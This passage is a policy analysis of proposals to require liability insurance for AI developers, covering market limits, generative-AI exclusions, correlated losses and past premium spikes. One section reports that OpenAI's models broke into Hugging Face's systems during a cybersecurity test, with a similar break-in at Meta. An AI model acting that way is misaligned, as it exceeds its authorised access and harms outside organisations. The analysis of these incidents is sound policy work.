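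Trout's proposal answers the fifth question, what happens if there is no cover, more fully than any other. But Trout does not say what developers should do between the start of the duty to insure and the pool's first policy. He calls halting AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory", so a drafter following him should delay the duty until the pool is ready.

His two papers together also leave a wide gap between liability and insurance. If liability were capped at $200 billion and insurance at $2 billion, the policy would pay the first 1% of the largest claim. The developer would then have to pay from its own assets, followed by the government, which Trout expects to cover risks that nobody can insure.

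Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also called for insurance on the nuclear model, but he does not specify the terms. The nuclear model involves much more than a duty to buy insurance. The law concentrates liability on the plant's operator. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriting company, provides the liability cover, and a mutual insures some other risks. The mutual's members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. If a legislature copied only the duty to insure, AI developers might find no insurer willing to cover them, as the nuclear industry did in its early days before the government intervened.

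### Two model bills without a firm duty to insure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states known as the ARCH Act, creates liability without requiring insurance or any other financial security. It makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm if they train models with more than a set amount of computing power, provisionally 10²⁶ operations. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Liability has no cap, and every frontier developer that contributed to the model is jointly and severally liable.

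The bill's findings describe harms too large for any victim or business user to absorb or insure against. But the bill does nothing to ensure that the developer can pay for them, which is the judgment-proof problem.

Adding an insurance requirement to the bill would not be enough, because another clause could void the policy. That clause voids any contract that obliges someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for this liability, and a liability insurance policy is such a contract. The drafters probably meant to stop developers from shifting liability to their business customers, and a court might read the clause that way. But a state that wants developers to be insured should exempt insurance explicitly.

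The thresholds would also trouble an insurer. The bill counts deaths over any 12-month period, so a developer might learn only at the hundredth death that it was strictly liable for the previous 99. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them during the next five years. Victims could then sue up to six years after discovering their injury. An insurance mandate added to this bill would need to specify which year's policy pays.

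An older model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have let a new federal agency decide whether to require insurance. According to *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading by the blogger thezvi, developers of "high-concern" systems would have needed permits from the agency, and a plan for obtaining insurance would have improved an applicant's score. The bill also imposed strict liability, with some exceptions.

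The duty to insure would therefore have existed only if the agency created it. If insurance became scarce, the agency could presumably have dropped the requirement or accepted another safeguard. That would have made the bill easy to adapt, but victims could not have relied on any particular amount of cover.

The group behind that bill issued a new version in April 2025. Center for AI Policy (2025) listed key provisions including independent audits, deployment permits and liability reform, with an exemption for developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, but did not list insurance. Before citing the 2025 bill as a precedent for a mandate, it would be worth checking whether its permit rules kept the 2024 power.

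### What the law requires so far

Neither of the two best-known state laws on frontier AI appears to require insurance. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the law limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, reporting and disclosure, but none of its section headings mentions insurance.

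Existing duties to insure, such as those on drivers, drone operators and nuclear operators, depend on the activity, whether or not it uses AI. Before claiming that no country requires AI developers or operators as such to insure, a drafter should check the laws of China, Vietnam and Kazakhstan in the original language, because a clause that encourages insurance is easy to mistake for one that requires it.

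Weil proposed amending the FRONTIER Act in late July 2026, the same month its sponsors introduced it in the House of Representatives. The bill succeeded the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) attributes to Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

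As introduced, the bill would make the largest frontier developers hire independent verification organisations. These private auditors, licensed by the government, would examine developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot scheme for up to five such organisations. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them from liability. Weil would keep the licensing and oversight but use insurers as the auditors.

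### Would insurers judge developers better than auditors?

Weil objects to independent verification because developers would choose and pay the people who certify them. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could shop for a generous rating. A lenient insurer, by contrast, has to pay the resulting claims. Weil's best historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products. Fire insurance underwriters backed its founding in 1894 because they lost money when buildings burned.

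Developers could choose the insurer that asked the fewest questions. Only the fear of future claims would stop insurers from competing to be lenient, and that fear is weaker when harm takes years to reach court. Trout reports that some scholars suspect underwriters of underpricing such risks to win business now and leaving the losses to their successors.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) responds to arguments like Weil's with the history of cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand that market. Officials and insurers hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, then reward customers for adopting them. Because insurers rewrote their policies every year, they also seemed more likely than a regulator to keep up with new threats.

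Most insurers priced cyber cover by a firm's revenue and industry because they could not tell how secure its systems were. They relied on long questionnaires, which miss a good deal. For example, a firm can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second check on top of a password) and still have old accounts without it. Insurers that inspected more thoroughly risked losing customers to competitors. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

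Some cyber insurers made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers they supplied sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, in case victims used the findings in court. This reduced the policyholder's liability without reducing the harm, and deprived insurers of the data they needed to set better prices. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never built the infrastructure to verify customers' controls.

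Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to recur with AI. Companies have little reason to publicise incidents, and a victim may never learn that an attacker used AI. There is also little agreement on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff except risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study. For other risks, they propose that governments require incident reports, audits and tests.

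Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring some controls, including multi-factor authentication. He adds that an insurer can stress-test an AI model far more cheaply than a nuclear reactor. Even a crude premium rises with a company's size and the scale at which it deploys AI, so it discourages reckless expansion. Trout's employer helps insurers price AI risk, so he has a stake in the answer, though he completed the research before joining.

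These improvements are real, but they came late, and scanning a network for known weaknesses is much easier than judging whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A successful insurance market also wouldn't show that insurers reduce risk. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI cover to grow as cyber cover did, into a business worth $16.5 billion in the United States. They may be right about growth while Schwarcz and Wolff are right about security, because an insurer can profit by pricing its average customer correctly.

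The small number of developers and the size of each policy are the best reason to think that frontier AI might turn out differently from cyber insurance. A cyber insurer with thousands of customers can misjudge many of them and still make money. An insurer that covers five frontier developers for $2 billion each can't rely on averages in the same way, so it has a strong reason to inspect each one. This argument supports a narrow mandate with high limits, but it gives little support to a mandate on thousands of businesses that use AI, where the cyber experience is probably a good guide.

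### The conditions for regulation by insurance

Trout tries to explain why insurers improve safety in some industries but not in others. He first asks whether firms would take too little care without insurance. If they would already be careful enough, insurance can only add moral hazard. He then considers whether the insurer has the means and the incentive to make careless firms more careful.

| Condition | Why it helps | Does frontier AI meet it? |
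|---|---|---|
| Uninsured firms take too little care | Insurers have something to correct | Yes for catastrophes; little evidence for small, frequent accidents |
| Policyholders are few and large | Inspecting each one is worth the cost | Yes |
| Cover is for rare, severe losses with high limits | The insurer cannot afford to wait and learn from claims | Only if the law requires such cover |
| Liability is clear and strict | Legal manoeuvres are a poor substitute for safety | Not under ordinary negligence law |
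| The insurer is a specialist or a mutual, with little competition | It keeps the benefits of its own safety research | Unlikely without a mandate |
| The risk and the law change slowly | The insurer can set prices and plan safety work | No |

Studies of environmental insurance support the third condition. Some found that cover for frequent, minor pollution led firms to take less care, or improved their care only slightly. Others found that cover for oil spills and leaks from storage tanks reduced harm. An example from the nuclear industry supports the fifth condition. Trout describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations once got a utility's top executives dismissed by sharing its ignored warnings with the company's board and the regulator.

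Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier developers considerably safer, but only against catastrophes and only under a carefully designed mandate. A broad mandate with limits of around $100 million and many permitted exclusions would achieve little. Insurers would probably sell the policies, exclude the worst risks, and learn about the rest only as claims came in.

He finds the judgment-proof problem weak for the largest companies, and his verdict does not depend much on it. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions when he wrote, so they could have paid that sum themselves, though smaller developers might not be able to. For the largest companies, he bases his argument on other distortions, including the race for market share, safety research that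 also benefits competitors, and overconfidence.

The premium alone probably could not correct these problems. If the premium were 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or 0.2% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $100 billion. To influence such a company, an insurer would have to make cover conditional on safety measures and be ready to refuse it. An insurer's ability to supervise a developer therefore depends largely on being able to withdraw.

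### How much disruption a mandate is worth

In the earlier example of the firm with 10 million in assets, the safety measure was worth 420,000 a year to society after its cost, but the insured firm adopted it only if that reduced its premium. Suppose that insurers withdraw one year in every 20 and the firm must stop work for that year. If insurers charge careful firms less, the mandate gains society about 8 million over the other 19 years. The mandate is then worthwhile if the lost year costs society less than that, after counting the accidents the shutdown avoids. If insurers ignore care, as Schwarcz and Wolff predict, the firm does not adopt the measure, so there is no gain from it to offset the shutdown. The mandate would still protect victims and deter the most dangerous activities, but a guarantee or a public fund might pay victims without stopping anyone's work.

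On present evidence, a legislature should not shut down the whole industry to keep insurers as supervisors, because nobody has yet shown that insurers can supervise frontier developers well. It should also have another safety check that would continue if insurers withdrew. California's reporting requirements are one such check. Schwarcz and Wolff welcome them, as does Trout on the other side of the debate, and they would also give insurers better data.

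If insurance is in short supply, how far to relax the duty to insure should depend on the developer's ability to pay claims itself. A developer that could pay a $20 billion judgment from its own assets could operate uninsured for a time with little loss to victims. Waiving the duty for a developer that could not pay would leave victims with nothing, so it would be safer to require less insurance or provide public cover.

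Relief from compulsory insurance should depend on evidence that the market as a whole has stopped offering cover. A developer that could get an exemption whenever one insurer turned it down would have no reason to listen to insurers.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who must insure | Harms | Amount | Accepted proof | If there is no cover | Who may relax the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
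| Weil, 2026 | Frontier developers | Those private capital can pay for | Government minimum, no figure | Insurance; captives not addressed | No provision for total withdrawal | Not stated |
| Trout, 2024 | Frontier developers | Critical AI Occurrences | No figure for cover; liability capped | Insurance, possibly from a mutual | Government backing for uninsurable risks | Not stated |
| Trout, 2025 | A few developers at the frontier | Specified catastrophes | About $2 billion or more | Highly rated insurer; no pure captives | Mutual or joint underwriting association | Not stated |
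| Bengio's call | AI developers | Left to drafters | Left to drafters | Insurance on the nuclear model | Left to drafters | Left to drafters |
| Responsible Advanced AI Act, 2024 | Permit applicants, if the agency requires it | Left to the agency | Left to the agency | Left to the agency | Left to the agency | The agency |
| Future of Life Institute, ARCH Act | Nobody | – | – | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Nobody | – | – | – | – | – |

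## Measuring what the market will supply

Before requiring insurance, a legislature can find out whether firms will be able to buy it. It should compare the required limit with the largest limits on sale, and check whether the policies cover the harms the law names. It should also count the insurers that would pay the claims, and work out what they would owe if one widely used AI model failed everywhere at once. A proposal that easily passes the first check can still fail the others.

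### The largest limits on sale

Policies that mention AI by name are a good place to start because their sellers have decided to cover it. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that standalone AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million. Premiums run from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes several of the sellers, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works.

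| Seller | What it covers | Highest limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | An AI model that performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | – |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | AI companies such as ElevenLabs | $50 million |
| Testudo (since January 2026) | Lawsuits against medium and large companies that use generative AI | – |
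| CFC (since June 2026) | AI risks, named explicitly in seven existing kinds of policy | – |

*A dash means that CSIS gives no limit for that seller.*

These products are not interchangeable. A drafter who wants people outside the contract to be compensated should count a performance guarantee such as aiSure as available cover only if the policy also pays third-party claims.

The best-known figure for a frontier developer's insurance cover is over a year old. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. That is 15% of the $2 billion Trout would require. Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on intangible assets, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide frontier models.

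One purchase doesn't establish the maximum coverage insurers would sell. OpenAI may have turned down a higher limit because of the price, and a mandate might attract new sellers. But Trout's conversations with insurers pointed to a similar ceiling of a few hundred million dollars.

Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own balance sheet, five times OpenAI's reported insurance limit. A mandate aimed at injuries or cyberattacks might not cover copyright at all, so the settlement is better evidence of how large claims can be than of a shortfall in the required cover. A drafter who wants a newer figure could check Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Such filings often warn that insurance may prove inadequate without giving a limit, so a legislature may have to ask developers directly.

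A policy's overall limit can also overstate its coverage for AI losses. CSIS reports that some insurers keep these losses within cyber and professional policies but pay only a small fraction of the overall limit for them. A firm could show a regulator a $50 million policy that pays at most $2 million for harm involving AI. The regulator would need to compare this smaller amount, called a sublimit, with the coverage the statute requires.

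### Reading the exclusions

Most businesses have no AI insurance policy and rely on commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage, among other things. Insurers often build these policies from standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Three optional ISO endorsements for generative AI became available in January 2026. Insurance Journal gives Verisk's descriptions of them.

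| Endorsement | Part of the policy it changes | Harm it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copyright claims. "Completed operations" means work the policyholder has finished, such as a building contractor's last job.

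The words "arising out of" make these exclusions broad. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate and nothing else on the job. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay.

The definition of generative AI is broad too. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that it includes any machine-based system trained on data that can create "content or responses". An insurer might argue that a delivery robot's steering commands are responses. The effect of a mandate for operators of such robots could then depend on how a court reads the word "responses" in an endorsement.

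Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that an insurer could have grounds to refuse a claim merely because the claimant alleges that AI was involved. Berkley wrote the exclusion for policies covering directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans, so it does not directly affect cover for a pedestrian hit by a robot. Still, a regulator would miss exclusions like this one if it searched policies only for the three ISO form numbers.

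Other policies fill only some of the gaps. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, technology errors and omissions policies are for firms that supply AI tools, and businesses that use the tools need other coverage. Product liability insurance may pay when AI controls a physical device, but not when an algorithm causes purely financial loss or discrimination.

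### From a filing to a lost policy

A US insurer generally has to file the wording of a new exclusion with state regulators before using it in its standard policies. Some states must approve the wording first, while others let the insurer use it unless they object. The exclusion removes cover only if an underwriter then decides to attach it to a customer's policy.

Most of the available figures concern the earlier steps. Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force. Rosanes (2026) cites the 2,369 figure in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, but that headline overstates what the review found, because the figure counts filing records, not policies. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states can create 40 records without changing any policy.

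Large insurers are preparing to use exclusions. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed either the ISO forms or their own versions by April. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026.

Regulators have mostly allowed these filings, although reported approval rates differ. The Information found that states had approved more than 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Insuraviews, a firm that tracks filings, found an approval rate of just over 41% and a rejection rate below 1%, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), an article from Big “I”, an association of independent insurance agents.

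Both figures may be right. Insuraviews looked at filings from 1 January to 21 April, and many of those without a decision were probably still pending. Others may have come from states where insurers need no formal approval. By its count, regulators accepted nearly every filing they had decided. They rejected a few because the definitions were vague, the exclusion was too broad, or it conflicted with a state's AI law. A state that enacted a mandate might therefore give its regulator a stronger reason to refuse exclusions that would defeat the mandate.

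An insurer does not have to use wording that has been approved. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion, and Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* reports similar statements from several other insurers. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an underwriter may apply only to riskier customers. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO endorsements at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

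Insurance News reports that, according to the broker Gallagher, the exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies, and the 2026 renewals should give the first real indication of how common they are. In September, however, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Such policies may pay for harm caused by AI because nothing in them says otherwise, which the industry calls "silent" cover.

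Silent cover has some value to victims. *Gallagher Re* describes a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. But a mandate should not depend on cover that an insurer never meant to sell and can remove at the next renewal.

Competition may be discouraging insurers from adding the exclusions for now. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* that commercial insurance prices fell 5% worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, the ninth quarterly fall in a row. An insurer that adds a broad exclusion in such a market may lose the customer to one that doesn't. If prices rose and customers had fewer alternatives, insurers could attach exclusion forms they have already filed. A measurement taken in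 2026 may therefore overstate the cover available in a tighter market.

High coverage limits look particularly exposed to AI exclusions. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a firm's main policy runs out. Suppose a firm has a $1 million main policy without an AI exclusion and a $49 million excess policy with one. Its certificates would show $50 million of insurance, but only $1 million would be available for harm from generative AI.

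A state could settle much of this uncertainty by requiring insurers to report how many policies they renewed with an AI exclusion, broken down by industry and coverage limit. Without those numbers, it can tell that insurers have prepared to withdraw coverage through policy wording, but not how far they have withdrawn it.

### How insurers responded to the AI break-ins

In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had spent about four days inside its systems. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had broken in during a cybersecurity test. Meta disclosed a similar break-in in August. These incidents resemble Weil's example of a harm that private insurance should cover, since the victim was a third party and the loss was far from catastrophic.

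Verisk confirmed on 10 July, six days before Hugging Face's announcement, that it was working on new wording for agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own. CSIS cites this work and treats exclusion as the market's reaction, but the work can't have been a response to OpenAI's disclosure. It does show that insurers' advisers already saw a problem.

Executives' public comments since then have been more open to offering cover. In October, Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, said the industry had to "put arms around" AI liability, as it had with earlier emerging risks (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). Chubb had already filed exclusions by then, so his remark is not a promise to cover every AI risk. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create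 Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has an interest in narrower exclusions because brokers earn money by finding cover for clients.

Neither comment shows whether existing policies would pay for such a break-in. A review of the Hugging Face incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised them to check how their cyber and technology policies define "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover an AI agent's actions. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to rely on. It asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote.

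A July report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover that nobody has priced. AIUC sells explicit cover, so it benefits if customers distrust silent cover. Even so, a drafter who wants break-ins insured should require policies to name both break-ins and the resulting financial losses of outside organisations whose property is not physically damaged.

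### Counting the money behind the brands

Counting sellers overstates the number of independent insurers. Armilla, for example, is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. Its insurers are two syndicates run by Chaucer and Axis Capital at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. If both stopped supporting it, Armilla would have no policies to sell until it found replacements.

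When counting insurers, a legislature should list the company that must pay claims under each policy and that company's reinsurers. Five insurers that pass most of their AI risk to the same reinsurer could all lose capacity through one decision by that reinsurer. The insurers might keep some of the risk themselves, but probably with much lower limits.

Seven insurers made over 60% of the exclusion filings Insuraviews studied, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. Many relied on ISO's language, so a large part of the market could remove similar cover in the same renewal season without insurers coordinating.

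A mandate can shrink the market further by restricting which insurers qualify. Rosanes reports that no *admitted* product replaces the cover that the ISO exclusions remove. An admitted insurer has a state licence and follows the state's rules on policy forms, and a state guarantee fund usually pays some claims if the insurer fails. Non-admitted insurers can often sell cover for unusual risks through brokers. A mandate that accepts only admitted insurers would in principle protect victims better, but firms whose general policies exclude AI might have no way to comply.

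### One faulty model and a thousand policies

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $2 million each. Every customer has a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full amount, so the insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $20 million. If the accidents are unrelated, claims will total more than $40 million in fewer than one year in 100.

Now suppose 600 of the customers use the same AI model, and their 1% chance of a loss is the chance that the model fails for all of them at once. The insurer's average cost is still $20 million a year, but in a year when the model fails, it owes those customers alone $1.2 billion, as much as it expects to pay in 60 years.

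Kalinich says that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Reinsurance helps less than usual, because the reinsurer may also cover other insurers whose customers use the same model. Cyber insurers already face some risk of many customers having losses at once. In the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which CSIS itself mentions, one supplier's faulty update disrupted computers at many companies. CSIS therefore contrasts AI with cyber insurance too sharply when it says that a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. Still, a few general-purpose models could connect even more kinds of claim.

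A drafter can test for accumulation by asking each insurer how many of its customers depend on each major model and the most it would pay out for a single fault that affected many of them. Many insurers may not know the answers. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, most answers rested on opinion rather than data, and insurers collected little information about customers' use of AI. An insurer that can't estimate its total exposure has good reason to keep coverage limits low.

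This risk depends on who must insure. If a developer has one policy with a yearly limit of $300 million, its insurers owe at most that much for the year, however many businesses the model harms. If thousands of users each have their own policy, there is no shared limit on what insurers owe unless they write one into the policies. Insurers can therefore limit their losses more easily when the duty to insure falls on developers, but victims of a large failure may have to share too little money.

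### Can insurers cover a risk without data?

Insurers often judge new risks by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. The criteria concern whether insurers can estimate losses, sell cover on workable terms and do so lawfully. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI. Its research summary, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), singles out three problems: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and insurers' lack of information about their customers' AI.

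CSIS reports these correctly in its main discussion but substitutes loss frequency for average loss in its list of key judgments. The difference matters to a legislature deciding whether to wait. The Geneva Association expects AI losses to become frequent enough to study in the medium term, so time should help with the frequency criterion, but more data won't reduce the largest possible loss.

The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion. It also finds AI built for narrow tasks, such as prediction or classification, much easier to insure than generative AI. An insurance mandate limited to particular machines could therefore work even if one covering all AI systems would not.

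The chart of coverage gaps that CSIS presents as a picture of insurers' retreat also needs careful reading. The Geneva Association adapted it from one Aon made in 2023, before the ISO exclusions existed. CSIS counts 90 of its 112 combinations of harm and policy as excluded, but their label is "excluded, unless customised", and many are combinations no buyer would expect to be covered, such as a product recall under an employment policy. CSIS reads the chart as showing cover for bodily injury and property damage under general and product liability, and for privacy breaches under cyber insurance.

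Insurers have sometimes covered new risks with little data. They insured communications satellites in the 1960s after very few launches and nuclear reactors before there was a long record of accidents, and they sold the first cyber policies in the late 1990s. The Geneva Association urges insurers to model scenarios and try out AI products now instead of waiting for perfect data. In its survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, over 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The association calls this willingness to pay surprisingly high and warns that it should be interpreted cautiously.

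These precedents are good evidence against the claim that AI is uninsurable, but weaker evidence that insurers will offer high limits when a law requires them. A satellite's owner can insure it for a known value, whereas an AI developer's liability to third parties has no natural limit. Early cyber policies had very low limits, and reactor cover relied on pooled private insurance, with a federal promise to cover losses above it. CSIS recommends a federal backstop for AI as well. Based on these precedents, insurers are likely to offer some AI cover before they have good data, in amounts they can afford to lose.

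### What could firms buy today?

| Duty to insure | Is the limit on sale? | Harms the cover could include | Could firms comply in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of robots and similar machines, at the European Parliament's 2020 ceilings | Yes, for a single accident | Injury and property damage, if the policy has no AI exclusion | Probably, for most operators |
| Businesses that use generative AI, up to $25 million each | Yes, from specialists | Errors and some lawsuits, depending on the policy | Some could; nobody has tested supply for thousands at once |
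| Frontier developers, around $300 million each | One reported purchase | Injury, property damage and break-ins, if the wording names them | Perhaps one or two developers |
| Frontier developers, $2 billion each | No reported purchase comes close | Catastrophes that insurers usually exclude | No, unless a mutual or pool supplies the cover |

Parliament's model comes closest to what insurers already sell, as long as the list of high-risk systems is short and consists mainly of physical machines. A backend operator whose model runs in thousands of those systems would find the requirement much harder to meet. Trout's $2 billion mandate fails the test, as he expected, and a duty to insure all of the uncapped liability in the ARCH Act would fail too. Bengio's call and the 2024 Responsible Advanced AI Act can't be tested until somebody sets an amount.

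Weil's proposal depends on the minimum coverage the government requires. Requiring $300 million looks realistic for one large developer because OpenAI reportedly bought that much. Five developers would need $1.5 billion, possibly from the same insurers and reinsurers, and insurers willing to cover one developer might not be willing to cover all five. Before setting the amount, a legislature should ask insurers for written offers on policies that name the required harms, assuming every developer will be buying at the same time.

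## Testing a proposal against a premium spike

A firm that can afford compulsory cover this year may not be able to afford it in two years, even if it is no more dangerous. Liability premiums tend to stay low for several years and then jump. Gron and Lucas (1998), in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles*, describe the pattern as periods of high prices and rationing followed by periods of expansion. Insurers call the expensive phase a hard market and the cheap phase a soft one. Winter (1991), in *The Liability Insurance Market*, thought the swings were growing and since the 1960s had increasingly affected liability insurance in particular.

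Commercial insurance prices had fallen for nine quarters in a row by autumn 2026. A legislature that checks affordability only at those prices won't learn whether companies could still afford the required cover if prices rose sharply.

### The American liability crisis of 1984–86

The best-documented premium spike hit American businesses, towns and doctors in the mid-1980s. *The National Implications of Liability Reforms* (Viscusi and Born, 1994) compiles the figures from insurers' reports to state regulators.

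| Year | General liability premiums | Losses per dollar of premium | Implied losses | Malpractice premiums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $6.5 billion | $1.08 | $7.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 1985 | $11.5 billion | $1.17 | $13.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 1986 | $19.4 billion | $0.79 | $15.3 billion | $4.5 billion |

*Implied losses multiply the two columns before them, so they are approximate. They include insurers' forecasts of claims not yet paid.*

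General liability premiums tripled in two years, while car insurance premiums rose 30% and home insurance premiums 13%. In 1985 premiums rose quickly but losses rose faster. In 1986 premiums rose 69% while losses rose only about 14%, so new losses explain much less of the premium increase in the second year than in the first.

These totals mix the price of cover with the amount sold. GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1988) reports a survey of what individual buyers paid. Among large organisations, the median premium rose 54% between 1985 and 1986 for a main general liability policy and 214% for excess policies. Small businesses reported a median rise of 14% for their main policies. Of 92 large organisations whose main policy became more expensive, 64 ended up with the same cover or less.

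Even so, most of them could afford the premiums. Liability insurance cost the large organisations 0.3% of their annual receipts in 1985 and 0.6% in 1986, while it cost the small ones 1.0% and then 1.2%. GAO thought the increase was unlikely to threaten the survival of the large organisations, but it warned that it could not identify small groups in serious trouble from its sample. It drew the sample from business associations and sent out the questionnaires in 1987, so firms that had already closed probably did not answer.

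Time reported that a public transit district in Southern California came within nine hours of taking all 2,500 of its buses off the road because it had no insurer. Its yearly premium rose from $67,000 to $3.2 million. Viscusi and Born list towns that closed playgrounds, an American private aircraft industry that virtually shut down, and vaccine makers that nearly all stopped production. Firms under an AI mandate would be more like these organizations than like GAO's typical respondent, because they would need high coverage limits for an unusual risk.

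### Why premiums jump

One explanation for a premium spike is that insurers have lost some of their surplus, which is their own money. Suppose an insurer with a surplus of $100 million sells policies worth $100 million a year in premiums, then finds that claims on old policies will cost $30 million more than it had set aside. Its surplus falls to $70 million, so to keep the same ratio of premiums to surplus it can sell only $70 million of new policies. If many insurers make the same discovery at once, their customers compete for less cover and the price rises. According to *Availability Crises in Insurance Markets*, crises usually follow sudden, large losses of surplus like this one.

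Ralph Winter and Anne Gron developed this capacity-constraint theory. It assumes that insurers are slow to replace lost capital, since investors would otherwise refill the surplus as soon as prices rose. Gron (1994), in *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets*, contrasts it with "arbitrage" theories, which attribute the cycle largely to delays and reporting practices. The two kinds of theory make different predictions. If capital is the constraint, the margin between premiums and insurers' costs should widen when capital is low. Gron (1994), in *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets*, found support for this in industry figures for 1949–90.

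Claims on old policies help explain why insurers are slow to attract new capital. If an insurer owes $100 million on past claims and has only $80 million, the first $20 million from new investors goes toward policies that will bring in no further premium. *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets* (Cummins and Danzon, 1997) includes this obstacle in its model. Insurers raised unprecedented amounts of outside capital in 1985 and 1986, but Gron and Lucas found that such sums are generally small compared with the capital lost, and that insurers rebuild mainly from later profits. Customers therefore pay for much of the recovery through higher premiums, whether or not they caused the losses.

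Insurers also raise prices because they expect more claims. In the 1980s, most of the increase in recorded losses came from forecasts, and the payments followed later. A higher forecast makes next year's policy more expensive and also reduces the insurer's capital, because policies already sold are now expected to cost more. Lower interest rates raise premiums too. A $1 million claim payable in five years requires about $620,000 today if investments earn 10% a year, but about $750,000 if they earn 6%, so the premium must rise by a fifth to cover the same claim.

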